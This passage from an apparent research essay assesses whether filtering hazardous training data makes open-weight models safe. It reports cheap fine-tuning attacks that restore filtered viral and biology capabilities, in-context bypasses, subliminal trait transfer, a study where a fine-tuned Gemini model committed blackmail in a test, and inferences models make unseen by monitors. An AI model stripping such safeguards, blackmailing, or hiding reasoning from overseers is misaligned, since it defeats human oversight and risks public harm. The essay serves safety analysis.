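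The effect was uneven across virus families, which these averages don't show. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and filtering tended to do the most damage on families that those models predicted well. Filtering can't take much away where a model would have learned little anyway, and ESM-2 models are weaker on viruses than other protein models are. So even if a developer reports an average drop across all viruses, filtering may have made almost no difference to the virus that a reviewer is worried about.

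### What it cost to get the ability back

Maiwald and colleagues next trained the filtered models on the viral proteins that had been left out of their training data. They counted an ability as recovered once a filtered model did at least as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. In the most expensive case, recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost less than $80. In October 2026, AISI described the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

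Some less worrying groups cost more to recover than the most worrying ones. In the 650-million-parameter models, recovering proteins from viruses on government biosecurity lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4 to $6 at the same prices. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.) Influenza A and the other human-infecting viruses had recovered by the researchers' first check, at a cost of at most $2.

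Recovery had small side effects. The 650-million-parameter models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026, while closing a gap of about 0.4 on proteins from human-infecting viruses. Scores on some individual mutation experiments also stayed below the unfiltered model's level after the average had recovered. These effects would do little to stop someone who only cares about viruses. The $80 covers computing but not the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. They tested only ordinary fine-tuning and suspect that cheaper attacks exist.

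None of these tests measures harm. A lower loss on viral proteins doesn't mean that a model can design a dangerous virus, and no benchmark yet connects the two. The experiment therefore shows how easily a filtered ability can return, but not how dangerous that ability was.

### What the models learned from other data

The same study also tested how far learning from one kind of data carries over to another. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing some virus families from the training data mostly hurt predictions for those families and left the others nearly unchanged, so the models apparently had to train on a family to predict it well. This supports restricting data on particular viruses, though the restriction would protect only against the viruses it covers.

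In a second test, the researchers left retroviruses out of the recovery data. Restoring the model's performance on the other virus families took about the same resources as before, so an attacker interested in those families would gain little from the data on retroviruses, which accounted for most of the performance lost to filtering.

In a third result, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any such training. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved when trained on the same data, and the filtered model never caught up. Still, the filtered model regained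 part of the ability without training on any more viral data. A developer's promise to keep hazardous data out of all later training therefore does not guarantee that the ability will stay at its original level.

### Ten thousand steps for about fifty dollars

Filtering may be cheap to undo even in language models, which could be a harder target than protein models because protein models are small and viral sequences are easy to find. *Deep Ignorance* seems to support that contrast, since its filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing its filter would cost less than $100 in computing.

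The number of steps makes the attack seem larger than it was, because each step was small. A step covered 16 passages of about 2,000 tokens each, or roughly 33,000 tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the attack's 305 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs (6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations). A current chip running at a third of its top speed does that in about ten hours. At the $5 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the whole attack costs about $50, or half a cent per step. Pretraining the same model took 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack.

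This estimate covers only the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. O'Brien reports in a LessWrong summary of the experiment that the attacked models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Fully undoing the filter would therefore cost more, though nobody has measured how much. Even at ten times the estimate, it would cost only $500.

The claim of "more than ten times the resistance" of earlier safeguards is true, but the baseline is very low. If an attacker could strip an earlier safeguard for a few dollars, a tenfold improvement raises the cost to a few tens of dollars. Safety cases would be easier to judge if developers stated tamper resistance in money, data and expertise as well as in steps.

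### Handing the model what it lacks

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers close to bioweapons knowledge. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the researchers put the abstract in the prompt, which shows that they could still use facts that filtering had removed from their training data.

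Circuit breaking blocked this, but when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences worked. Maiwald and colleagues expect a similar weakness in protein models that look up related sequences as they run.

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues argued that giving a filtered model a search tool matters less than it seems. An attacker who can find hazardous text with the tool can read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for a model that only repeats the text, but it is much weaker for one that can explain the text, combine it with other sources and work out what to do when a step fails.

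### O'Brien's reassessment

O'Brien has since come to the same conclusion. In the fall of 2026 he wrote on LessWrong that he was somewhat worried his paper had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He did not withdraw any result, but he regretted writing as a defender showing what filtering can do, when he should have taken the attacker's side and stressed that it is insufficient for open-weight models. He called the footnote about search tools a bad forecast, based on the chatbots of summer 2025. A year later he already knew how to code but still got "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents running his experiments around the clock, so having access to the information had not made the model's help redundant.

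He now thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will become ineffective as models improve. A robust solution would stop an open-weight model from learning the target knowledge later or reasoning about it in context. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem that developers have barely begun to work on.

The replies were mostly about which developers the technical point applied to, not the point itself. One commenter had seen little discussion of filtering from open-model developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another thought the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. O'Brien gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since its benchmark scores were close to those of the best closed models. That commenter doubted the scores, and also doubted that the version with downloadable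 weights would be as good. A third commenter had gone from pessimism about filtering to optimism, the opposite of O'Brien's change.

If the second commenter is right, the filter adds little to the safety argument, because a model too weak to help with a weapon is safe with or without it. If O'Brien is right, filtering matters most for the models that can make the best use of a pasted document. Neither possibility supports an inability argument based on the filter alone.

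### Does the price rise fast enough?

Defenders of filtering can point out that recovery takes more data as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data to catch up. Larger models did improve more with each step, but they started so much further behind that they needed more data overall. They conclude that the amount of data needed could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

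To recover, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 0.25% to 0.42% as many tokens as it had used in pretraining. If that share also held for a model that cost $10 million to pretrain, undoing its filter would cost roughly $25,000 to $42,000. That would deter a lone amateur, but hardly a state or a well-funded group. The share is uncertain. It grew with model size in these experiments but shrank with model size in Rathi and Radford's language models. For medical text, Glarou and Jaggi measured a share of at most 0.010%, which would lower the cost to at most $1,000. The cost would also fall over time, because computing gets cheaper every year and released weights stay available.

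The better answer is that computing was never the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, based on the cost of the fairly harmless WMDP quiz and its datasets, that collecting good material for an attack might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert input, and that truly hazardous material would be harder still to collect. This is a reasonable guess about weapons knowledge, which is scattered, partly secret and hard for a layperson to check. It is wrong for viral proteins, which are already labeled in public databases. How durable a filter is therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to get, not on the model.

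### Controlling the data

If scarce data protects a filtered model, governments could try to keep that data scarce. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data at the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling such data through five Biosecurity Data Levels.

Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 adds data on the behavior of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect. Level 3 adds data on traits like transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect humans, and level 4 covers data on variants that are worse than the natural ones. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with co-author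 Jassi Pannu, estimates that about 1% of biological data would face additional restrictions.

Controls would get stricter with each level. At level 1, a provider would manage access and keep logs. Level 2 would require accredited identities, and level 3 would require approval of each use. At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they bring in their code and can take out only checked results. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights out. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists on government grants. Decisions would have fixed deadlines and a right of appeal.

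Bloomfield and colleagues say such controls could make open models safer to release, because an attacker could no longer get the data for fine-tuning. The finding that protein models need data on a particular virus family to get good at it supports their argument. But their rules would apply only to newly created data. The sequences Maiwald and colleagues used to restore their models are already public, so the proposal would not have stopped that attack.

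Filtering is most promising for measurements that don't exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't easily work out from a genome alone how transmissible or virulent a virus is, so it needs laboratory results, which are expensive to produce. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models generalise well from such data. The partial recovery from non-viral measurements is an early sign that this could happen.

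The proposal also has practical difficulties. Existing research environments handle health records and have not had to support large AI training runs. Other countries with major biology laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, since a dataset published in one country can be downloaded in any other. The controls could also cause delays. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the idea, asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but somebody has to recognise the outbreak first, and that depends partly on early data sharing.

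### Keeping the weights

A developer can also control who uses the model and how. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to a tool's risk and checking that users are legitimate, which also allows oversight of how they use it. The developer of a closed model already has this kind of control, because outsiders can't fine-tune the model without permission and the developer can screen what they upload. O'Brien and colleagues even see an advantage in filtered models being able to read material that was left out of their training data. A company could connect its model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only.

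Premise 5 is much easier to defend under these conditions. A company that sells fine-tuning still faces a risk, because the protein model partly recovered from permitted data, and screening uploads for hazardous content would not have caught that. The defence now relies on locked weights, vetted users and monitored prompts, so the developer is making what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which fails if someone steals the weights. The filter would still help after a theft, since the thief would get a model that needs more work, but how much it helps depends on how much more work is needed.

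## The case that no one knows the corpus once AI systems build it

How much work a thief still has to do depends on what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues knew what their filter had removed because every protein in their data was labelled with its organism. Web pages aren't labelled by whether they would help someone build a weapon. Developers of language models increasingly use other AI models to label the text, choose what to keep and write more of it. The sceptical view is that premises 1 and 2 then fail, because nobody has a complete record of the corpus or can know that the filter removed the hazardous content. A developer who reports having removed it is relying on one model's classification of text that another model may have written.

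### How much of the work AI models do

People used to write the datasets, design the filtering rules and judge the results. Language models now do much of all three, according to Feng, Springer and colleagues' *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a public web corpus, relies on educational quality scores from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company SK Telecom trained three classifiers to sort text by quality, subject and difficulty, and used them to build a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

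AI models also rewrite web pages on a very large scale. An outside firm, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining data for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee. The firm generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion were web text that a model had rephrased, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA generated 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rewriting prompts to web pages of middling quality.

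The practice is spreading quickly. In December 2025, *K2-V2* (2025) described a "conservative" approach to pretraining, in which synthetic text had to derive from existing documents. Less than a year later, the same developers, at an Abu Dhabi university, produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of these models trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in total. AI models also wrote exercises for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026): exam-style questions modelled on public datasets, factual questions based on Wikipedia and 5.4 million summaries of court cases.

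AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have begun to run whole data pipelines. *No Second Run* (2026) describes one whose developers had collected proposed code changes. It turned more than 84% of them into tasks that an agent could attempt. After filtering, the logs of 1.1 million attempts supplied over 100 billion tokens for pretraining. In *Autodata* (2026), one agent writes a question about a computer science paper, another checks it, and a third decides whether to accept it. In *DataFlow-Harness* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code built a working pipeline unaided, with stages for writing, criticising and scoring examples.

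Some developers remove machine-written text instead. DeepSeek removed mass-generated web text from the 32-trillion-token corpus behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), to keep the model from deteriorating by training on other models' output. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it also removed the outputs of weaker models. DeepSeek made these choices for quality, and they don't bring people back into the process, since it still has to detect the machine-written text among trillions of tokens.

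### Readers, rules and sources

A developer may not know what its corpus contains because nobody has read the text, nobody wrote the rule that selected it, or no source document exists to check it against. These are separate problems, and AI causes only some of them.

No one could read a whole training corpus even when people wrote most of it. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, gets through 30 million words a year, so reading it all once would take about 375,000 working years. Human review has always meant choosing the sources, writing the rules and looking at samples. But an ordinary web page usually had a human author and perhaps some readers, while a synthetic page may have had neither.

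People are now letting AI models write the rules as well. In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) had models develop the cleaning instructions for 672 billion tokens of academic web text. In each round, one model looked for problems in 100 documents, a second wrote instructions for fixing them, a third applied the instructions to 500 documents, and a fourth graded 50 of the results. The best instructions went into the next round, and after 30 rounds the winning instructions were used to clean all the text. Medicine made up 216 billion of the tokens, in two categories, so the instructions for cleaning the medical text rested on 3,000 examples graded by a model. This loss is fairly easy to repair because the instructions are in ordinary language and an expert could read them before anyone uses them, whereas the rule that a trained classifier follows is spread across its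 weights and is much harder to inspect.

The lack of a source document is a bigger problem for premise 1. SK Telecom took topics from users' questions and science textbooks and had teacher models write explanations of them, to draw out the models' "parametric knowledge", or what they had stored in their weights. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company used stronger open models from other developers alongside its own for its next model. An accurate provenance record for such a text would list a prompt and the name of a model. The facts came from that model's corpus, which its developer may never have published.

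Synthetic text can still be traced to its sources, however. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company Pleias generated a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages. The source passages total about 80 million tokens, which two people could read in a year. Models trained on this corpus did badly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which suggests that limiting the sources limits what a model learns.

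Another experiment in the same paper suggests that it doesn't limit everything. The corpus contains reasoning traces, which are written-out steps towards each answer, produced by a model that had learned to write them from a leading AI model. The researchers trained a second model without the traces, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. Its recall of facts was only half a point lower on average, but its score on NuclearQA, a test of nuclear knowledge, was ten points lower. The traces may have taught the first model to reason more carefully without teaching it new facts. Either way, a reviewer who had read every Wikipedia article on the list would not have seen where those ten points came from.

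### What 99% recall leaves behind

If one token in 100,000 is hazardous, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size that K2-Horizon's largest model trained on, contains 150 million hazardous tokens. A filter with 99% recall would leave 1.5 million of them, the length of about fifteen novels. O'Brien and colleagues' list of blocked terms had 98% recall on its test set, and that rate would leave three million. A filter with 90% recall would leave 15 million.

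It is uncertain whether 1.5 million tokens are enough to teach a dangerous skill. Glarou and Jaggi restored a model's ability to predict medical papers with far fewer, but they trained it on those papers alone. Here, the hazardous text makes up only about one token in ten million. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones didn't learn more from the text that filtering had missed. Recall also counts every token equally, although one clear set of instructions could matter more than a thousand passing mentions. The hazardous text that remains is the text that was hardest for the filter to detect, so it is not a random sample.

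Rewriting can multiply the hazardous text that a filter misses. If a pipeline kept every page that passed the filter and added five reworded versions of the same length, 1.5 million hazardous tokens would become nine million, and the model would be trained on each fact in six different wordings. Research cited in *It's All Training* found that good rewriting helps a model memorise a text better than literal repetition does. Filtering only before the rewriting stage could therefore make the filter's mistakes more harmful.

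The 99% figure is hard to establish. To measure recall, a developer needs a set of documents it knows are hazardous, and hazardous documents are rare. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, someone would have to examine about ten million random documents to find a hundred. No team of experts will do that, so developers have AI models label the documents or write hazardous examples for the test.

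### Why the labeller has to know the hazard

A filter trained and tested on AI-made labels can miss the same hazardous documents as the labeller and still score well. For example, a labelling model might recognise 800 of 1,000 hazardous documents and mark the other 200 as harmless. If a filter trained on these labels catches 792 of the 800, its measured recall is 99%. If it also catches 20 of the 200 that the labeller missed, its true recall is 812 out of 1,000, or about 81%. In the corpus above, 28 million hazardous tokens would then remain instead of 1.5 million. The test can't reveal this, because it counts the 20 correct catches as false alarms and the 180 misses as correct decisions.

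Anthropic's filtering experiment had a problem of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best detector on test documents it had written, but the filter that relied on it failed on real web pages. NVIDIA found only after the training of Nemotron 3 Nano had begun that its quality classifiers had given high scores to translated advertisements and small talk. This mistake reduced quality somewhat. The developers could see it by looking at the documents with high scores, whereas a hazardous document that a classifier marks as harmless attracts no attention.

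Adding more AI models as checkers helps less if they share weaknesses. In Mi and colleagues' pipeline, the models that found the problems, wrote the instructions, cleaned the text and graded the results all came from OpenAI. If none of them recognised a certain kind of document, no stage would have caught it.

The labeller also needs knowledge of the subject it is looking for. A model whose training data never included the safe's nickname has no basis for flagging the Portuguese forum thread, or for flagging a laboratory step that looks routine without knowledge of what it makes possible. So a developer who wants a model to lack dangerous knowledge needs a model that has that knowledge to prepare the training data, and a model trained on well-filtered data is a poor choice for filtering the next corpus.

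Experts can make this easier by giving the labeller examples. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from papers that specialists had picked out. They also trained their classifier on biology documents that experts had labelled, and used AI-made labels only for general text. The filter then depends less on what the AI model has learned, but it still covers only the hazards that the experts thought to include.

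### How a teacher's knowledge gets past the filter

A teacher model that rewrites a document can add information that the document never contained. Many developers check the source documents and treat the rewrites as equally harmless. But a model asked to turn a harmless history of safes into a tutorial may add a way to crack them that it learned in its own training, and a filter that checked only the history would miss the addition.

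Developers could also filter the teacher's output for hazards. SK Telecom puts all its synthetic text through classifiers, but the ones it describes sort by quality, subject and difficulty, not by hazard. Even a hazard filter might not be enough. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a newsletter on AI safety research, reports an experiment in which training open models on harmless answers from stronger models closed as much as 71% of the gap in harmful capability between them.

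Automated searches are good at finding unwanted content when the exact text is known. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that a scan of 159.6 million synthetic documents in a science corpus found 17 in which a model had copied questions from well-known tests word for word. The same search would miss a dangerous method that a model had explained in its own words.

### Traits that pass through clean data

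In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said owls. The effect also appeared with several other animals, and with models including GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

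The effect depends mainly on the teacher and the student having developed from the same original weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves such a student towards the teacher, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error changes its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher whatever the outputs are about. A student with a different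 starting point has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the standing instructions used in its training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for an ordinary model. Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account. They used about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student, whose weights could all change, did so 3% of the time. But full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when there was far more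 data, and synthetic corpora are enormous.

The requirement for a shared starting point limits the danger in pretraining, where a new model begins with its own random weights. It limits the danger less in post-training, because a developer who trains specialised versions of a model and then distils them back into that model meets the requirement. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between unrelated models, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found it much weaker than between copies of the same model.

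Draganov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Feng and colleagues, tested an AI filter more directly. They had a teacher model with a hidden fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, answer ordinary questions. An AI judge that knew the target removed any answer in which it found even a subtle sign of that fondness. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including some built on a different model from the teacher. People and AI judges who later read the filtered data could often identify the traces. A filter for unknown hazards can't be told exactly what to look for, as this judge was.

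Google DeepMind encountered this problem in its own models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is post-training on example answers. Developers often take these answers from another model and delete the ones that show unwanted behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Engels and Nanda examined why this filtering works so badly. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, using answers from a different source each time. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to commit blackmail in a contrived test. Neither trait persisted when they used the answers that had originally trained Olmo, an open model.

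They then tried to find the examples responsible. For 734 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on those prompts alone removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts made almost no difference. The same happened with blackmail when they tried both methods on 540 prompts that involved role-play. Apparently, the remaining examples contain enough similar behaviour to teach it to the student even after the obvious ones are deleted, whereas replacement answers teach the student to do something else.

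Engels and Nanda list seven possible explanations and don't settle on one. They count their results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had different starting points. The remaining examples may contain versions of the trait too mild to notice, or the student may infer from the examples as a whole what kind of assistant it should be. A third trait, expressing distress under repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher. The results are preliminary and come from one model family.

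Subliminal learning and the Gemini experiments both concern traits much more than factual knowledge. A fondness for owls is a slight bias in how a model answers, and almost any text can transmit a bias. Instructions for a weapon consist of many specific facts, and nobody has shown that lists of numbers can transmit those. The closest result is in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), where a stronger version of the method made students more likely to produce particular phrases of several words. These findings therefore do less to weaken the argument that a model lacks weapons knowledge than the argument that it has no bad habits. But they do show that a developer can't infer what a student learned by checking its training examples one at a time.

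### The reply that AI filters do better than people

Defenders of AI-run filtering can reply that it replaces a few people with a list of keywords, not a careful human reader, and that an AI filter can apply a far subtler standard to every page. It is also fast. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. But a keyword check first cleared roughly nine-tenths of the corpus, and no model read that part.

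Some evidence suggests that AI models choose data better than people do. Mi and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter models on different corpora and averaged their scores on 18 tests. The model trained on text cleaned with AI-designed methods scored 44.1, against 42.4 for DCLM, a leading public corpus, and 36.5 for FineWeb-Edu. The comparison is not quite fair, since their corpus was entirely academic text and FineWeb-Edu already relied on AI-made labels. A better measure is the four-point gain over the same text before cleaning. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an agent devised a way of selecting image-and-text data that beat strong published methods with a tenth as much data, but only when the researchers made it build on earlier methods. Without that requirement, agents mostly adjusted what they already had.

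All of these comparisons measure how useful the data is. No published study appears to have compared AI models with human experts at finding hazardous documents in a real corpus, as premise 2 requires. Being good at selecting useful data might even make a model worse at finding hazardous documents. A model that selects text for its technical value is likely to keep a clear, detailed account of a dangerous procedure unless someone has also told it what to remove.

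The reply is more convincing on premise 1. K2-Horizon's developers released 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for the pipelines that produced it. Outsiders can search that corpus for a hazard nobody had thought of when it was built, which they can't do with a secret corpus, even one assembled by hand. So AI-written data doesn't rule out a complete record if the developer keeps everything and others can verify it, such as through signed records or random audits. But a complete record doesn't show which of its trillions of tokens are dangerous.

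## Whether a capability can arise without documents that teach it

Even if a developer identified and deleted every dangerous token, an inability argument would still need premise 3, that the capability depends on the deleted content. People who agree about everything else in filtering can disagree about this premise, often because they have different capabilities in mind.

A model might open the safe in the earlier example by recalling the trick from a document. Deleting such documents from the training data prevents this. The model might instead combine facts from permitted documents, such as the lock's patent and a repair manual's remark about which part wears out first. Or it might rediscover the trick by reasoning from mechanics or by trying things on a simulated lock until one works.

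Critics of premise 3 argue that whoever first worked out a hazardous method started from general science, so a good enough reasoner with the same textbooks could do it again. Defenders reply that a working method depends on many practical details that textbook principles don't supply. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), uses a distinction from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model has to observe an arbitrary fact, such as that *The Shining* came out in 1977, because no rule implies it. It can work out a systematic fact, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, without having seen it. In the case of the safe, the way a lever multiplies force is systematic, and the spot where the manufacturer hid an extra bolt is arbitrary. Much practical knowledge lies between the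 two. The best temperature for a reaction follows from chemistry in principle, but chemists usually find it by experiment because the calculation is too hard.

### Piecing a fact together from hints

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether a model can infer censored knowledge by combining hints scattered across its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 statements giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five cities identified only by number. Paris, for instance, was City 50337, about 16,900 km from Sydney. Each known city was at least 2,000 km from the numbered city, and the researchers added noise to the distances.

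Identifying City 50337 requires combining a few statements. When asked which city a number stood for, the ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also put 57% probability on the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning, so a person monitoring their output would not have seen the inference.

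In another task, models trained on single coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Other models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write the function as code, even x + 883, though they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

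Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage this in settings that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences. The city task is also easier than rebuilding deleted knowledge, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to learn which number belonged to it. A developer who filters out a weapon's production method is removing the equivalent of what GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris. The function tasks are closer to rebuilding deleted knowledge, but those models already knew arithmetic and Python.

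Later studies found that models make related inferences, mostly about their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to pick the riskier of two options and could then report that they were risky. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on a description of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German, and then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. A filter that looked only for examples of replies in German would have missed that description. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that was trained on 19th-century bird names and began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models learn more from a source when other training data supports its claims.

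These results weaken the claim that a model knows only what some document states. But nobody appears to have tested whether a current frontier model can rebuild a real scientific method from the hints left in its training data after filtering.

### How PaLM learned to translate

Some skills that look untaught have a source in the data, like the French that GPT-2 learned from quotations. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training data for the source of this ability. They used a language detector to find passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then matched sentences within each passage by meaning.

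About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation, yielding more than 30 million translated pairs. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs did nearly as well as one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard research collection, scoring 37.3 against 38.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

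Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch, replacing more and more of the foreign-language text with other text. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

| Text removed | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
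| All text detected as non-English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model's results fit premise 3. Translations made up only 0.5% of its training examples, but its score fell by 59% when they were removed. The larger model's score fell by less than 8%, presumably because it could learn each language from ordinary text and infer how they correspond. Even the version trained without detected non-English text could translate somewhat, though only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. The detector had missed some foreign text, and a shared alphabet gives a model further clues.

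When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, by contrast, filtering became more effective as models grew. The results may differ because the first two filters on PaLM's data removed examples of a skill but left plenty of French and English, while the medical filter removed the subject itself. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a filter tested on a small model will work as well on a large one.

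### Broad fields and narrow behaviours

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues similarly write that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. They don't explain why. They cite *Deep Ignorance* for the broad case, and Scale Labs' study of biological models and a study of toxic language for the narrow one.

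In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts, to the pretraining data. The resulting models were at first more toxic than models trained without that text, but less toxic once the researchers steered them away from such language. Apparently a model that has learned what toxicity is can avoid it more reliably. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that adding synthetic documents in which an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it improved models' behaviour more than removing discussion of misbehaving AIs did.

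These studies are good evidence that filtering is a poor way to shape a model's conduct. They are weaker evidence about narrow targets in general, because the comparison changes both the size of the target and whether it is knowledge or behaviour. A filter can remove a narrow body of knowledge if the remaining data contains little information about it, as happened with virus families in the protein models. The PaLM experiments show a narrow skill surviving because the retained data contained a lot of information about it.

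How much the retained data reveals about the target therefore seems to matter more than the target's size. If developers remove only the papers on one method in virology, a model might still reconstruct the method from other facts, most of which would be gone if they had removed all of virology. Developers like precise filters because they preserve more useful knowledge, but these filters also leave a capable model with more to reason from.

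Hacking seems more like translation than virology, in that a model can learn much of it without documents that teach it. Finding a flaw in a program and fixing one both require reading code and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend. A model that is good at debugging therefore has most of what it needs for hacking, even if its developer deleted every document about exploits from the training data.

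### Discoveries that no document contained

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that a model can do things no document taught it. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. AI models also contributed to a construction in which the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow break down in finite time. No training corpus could have contained these results.

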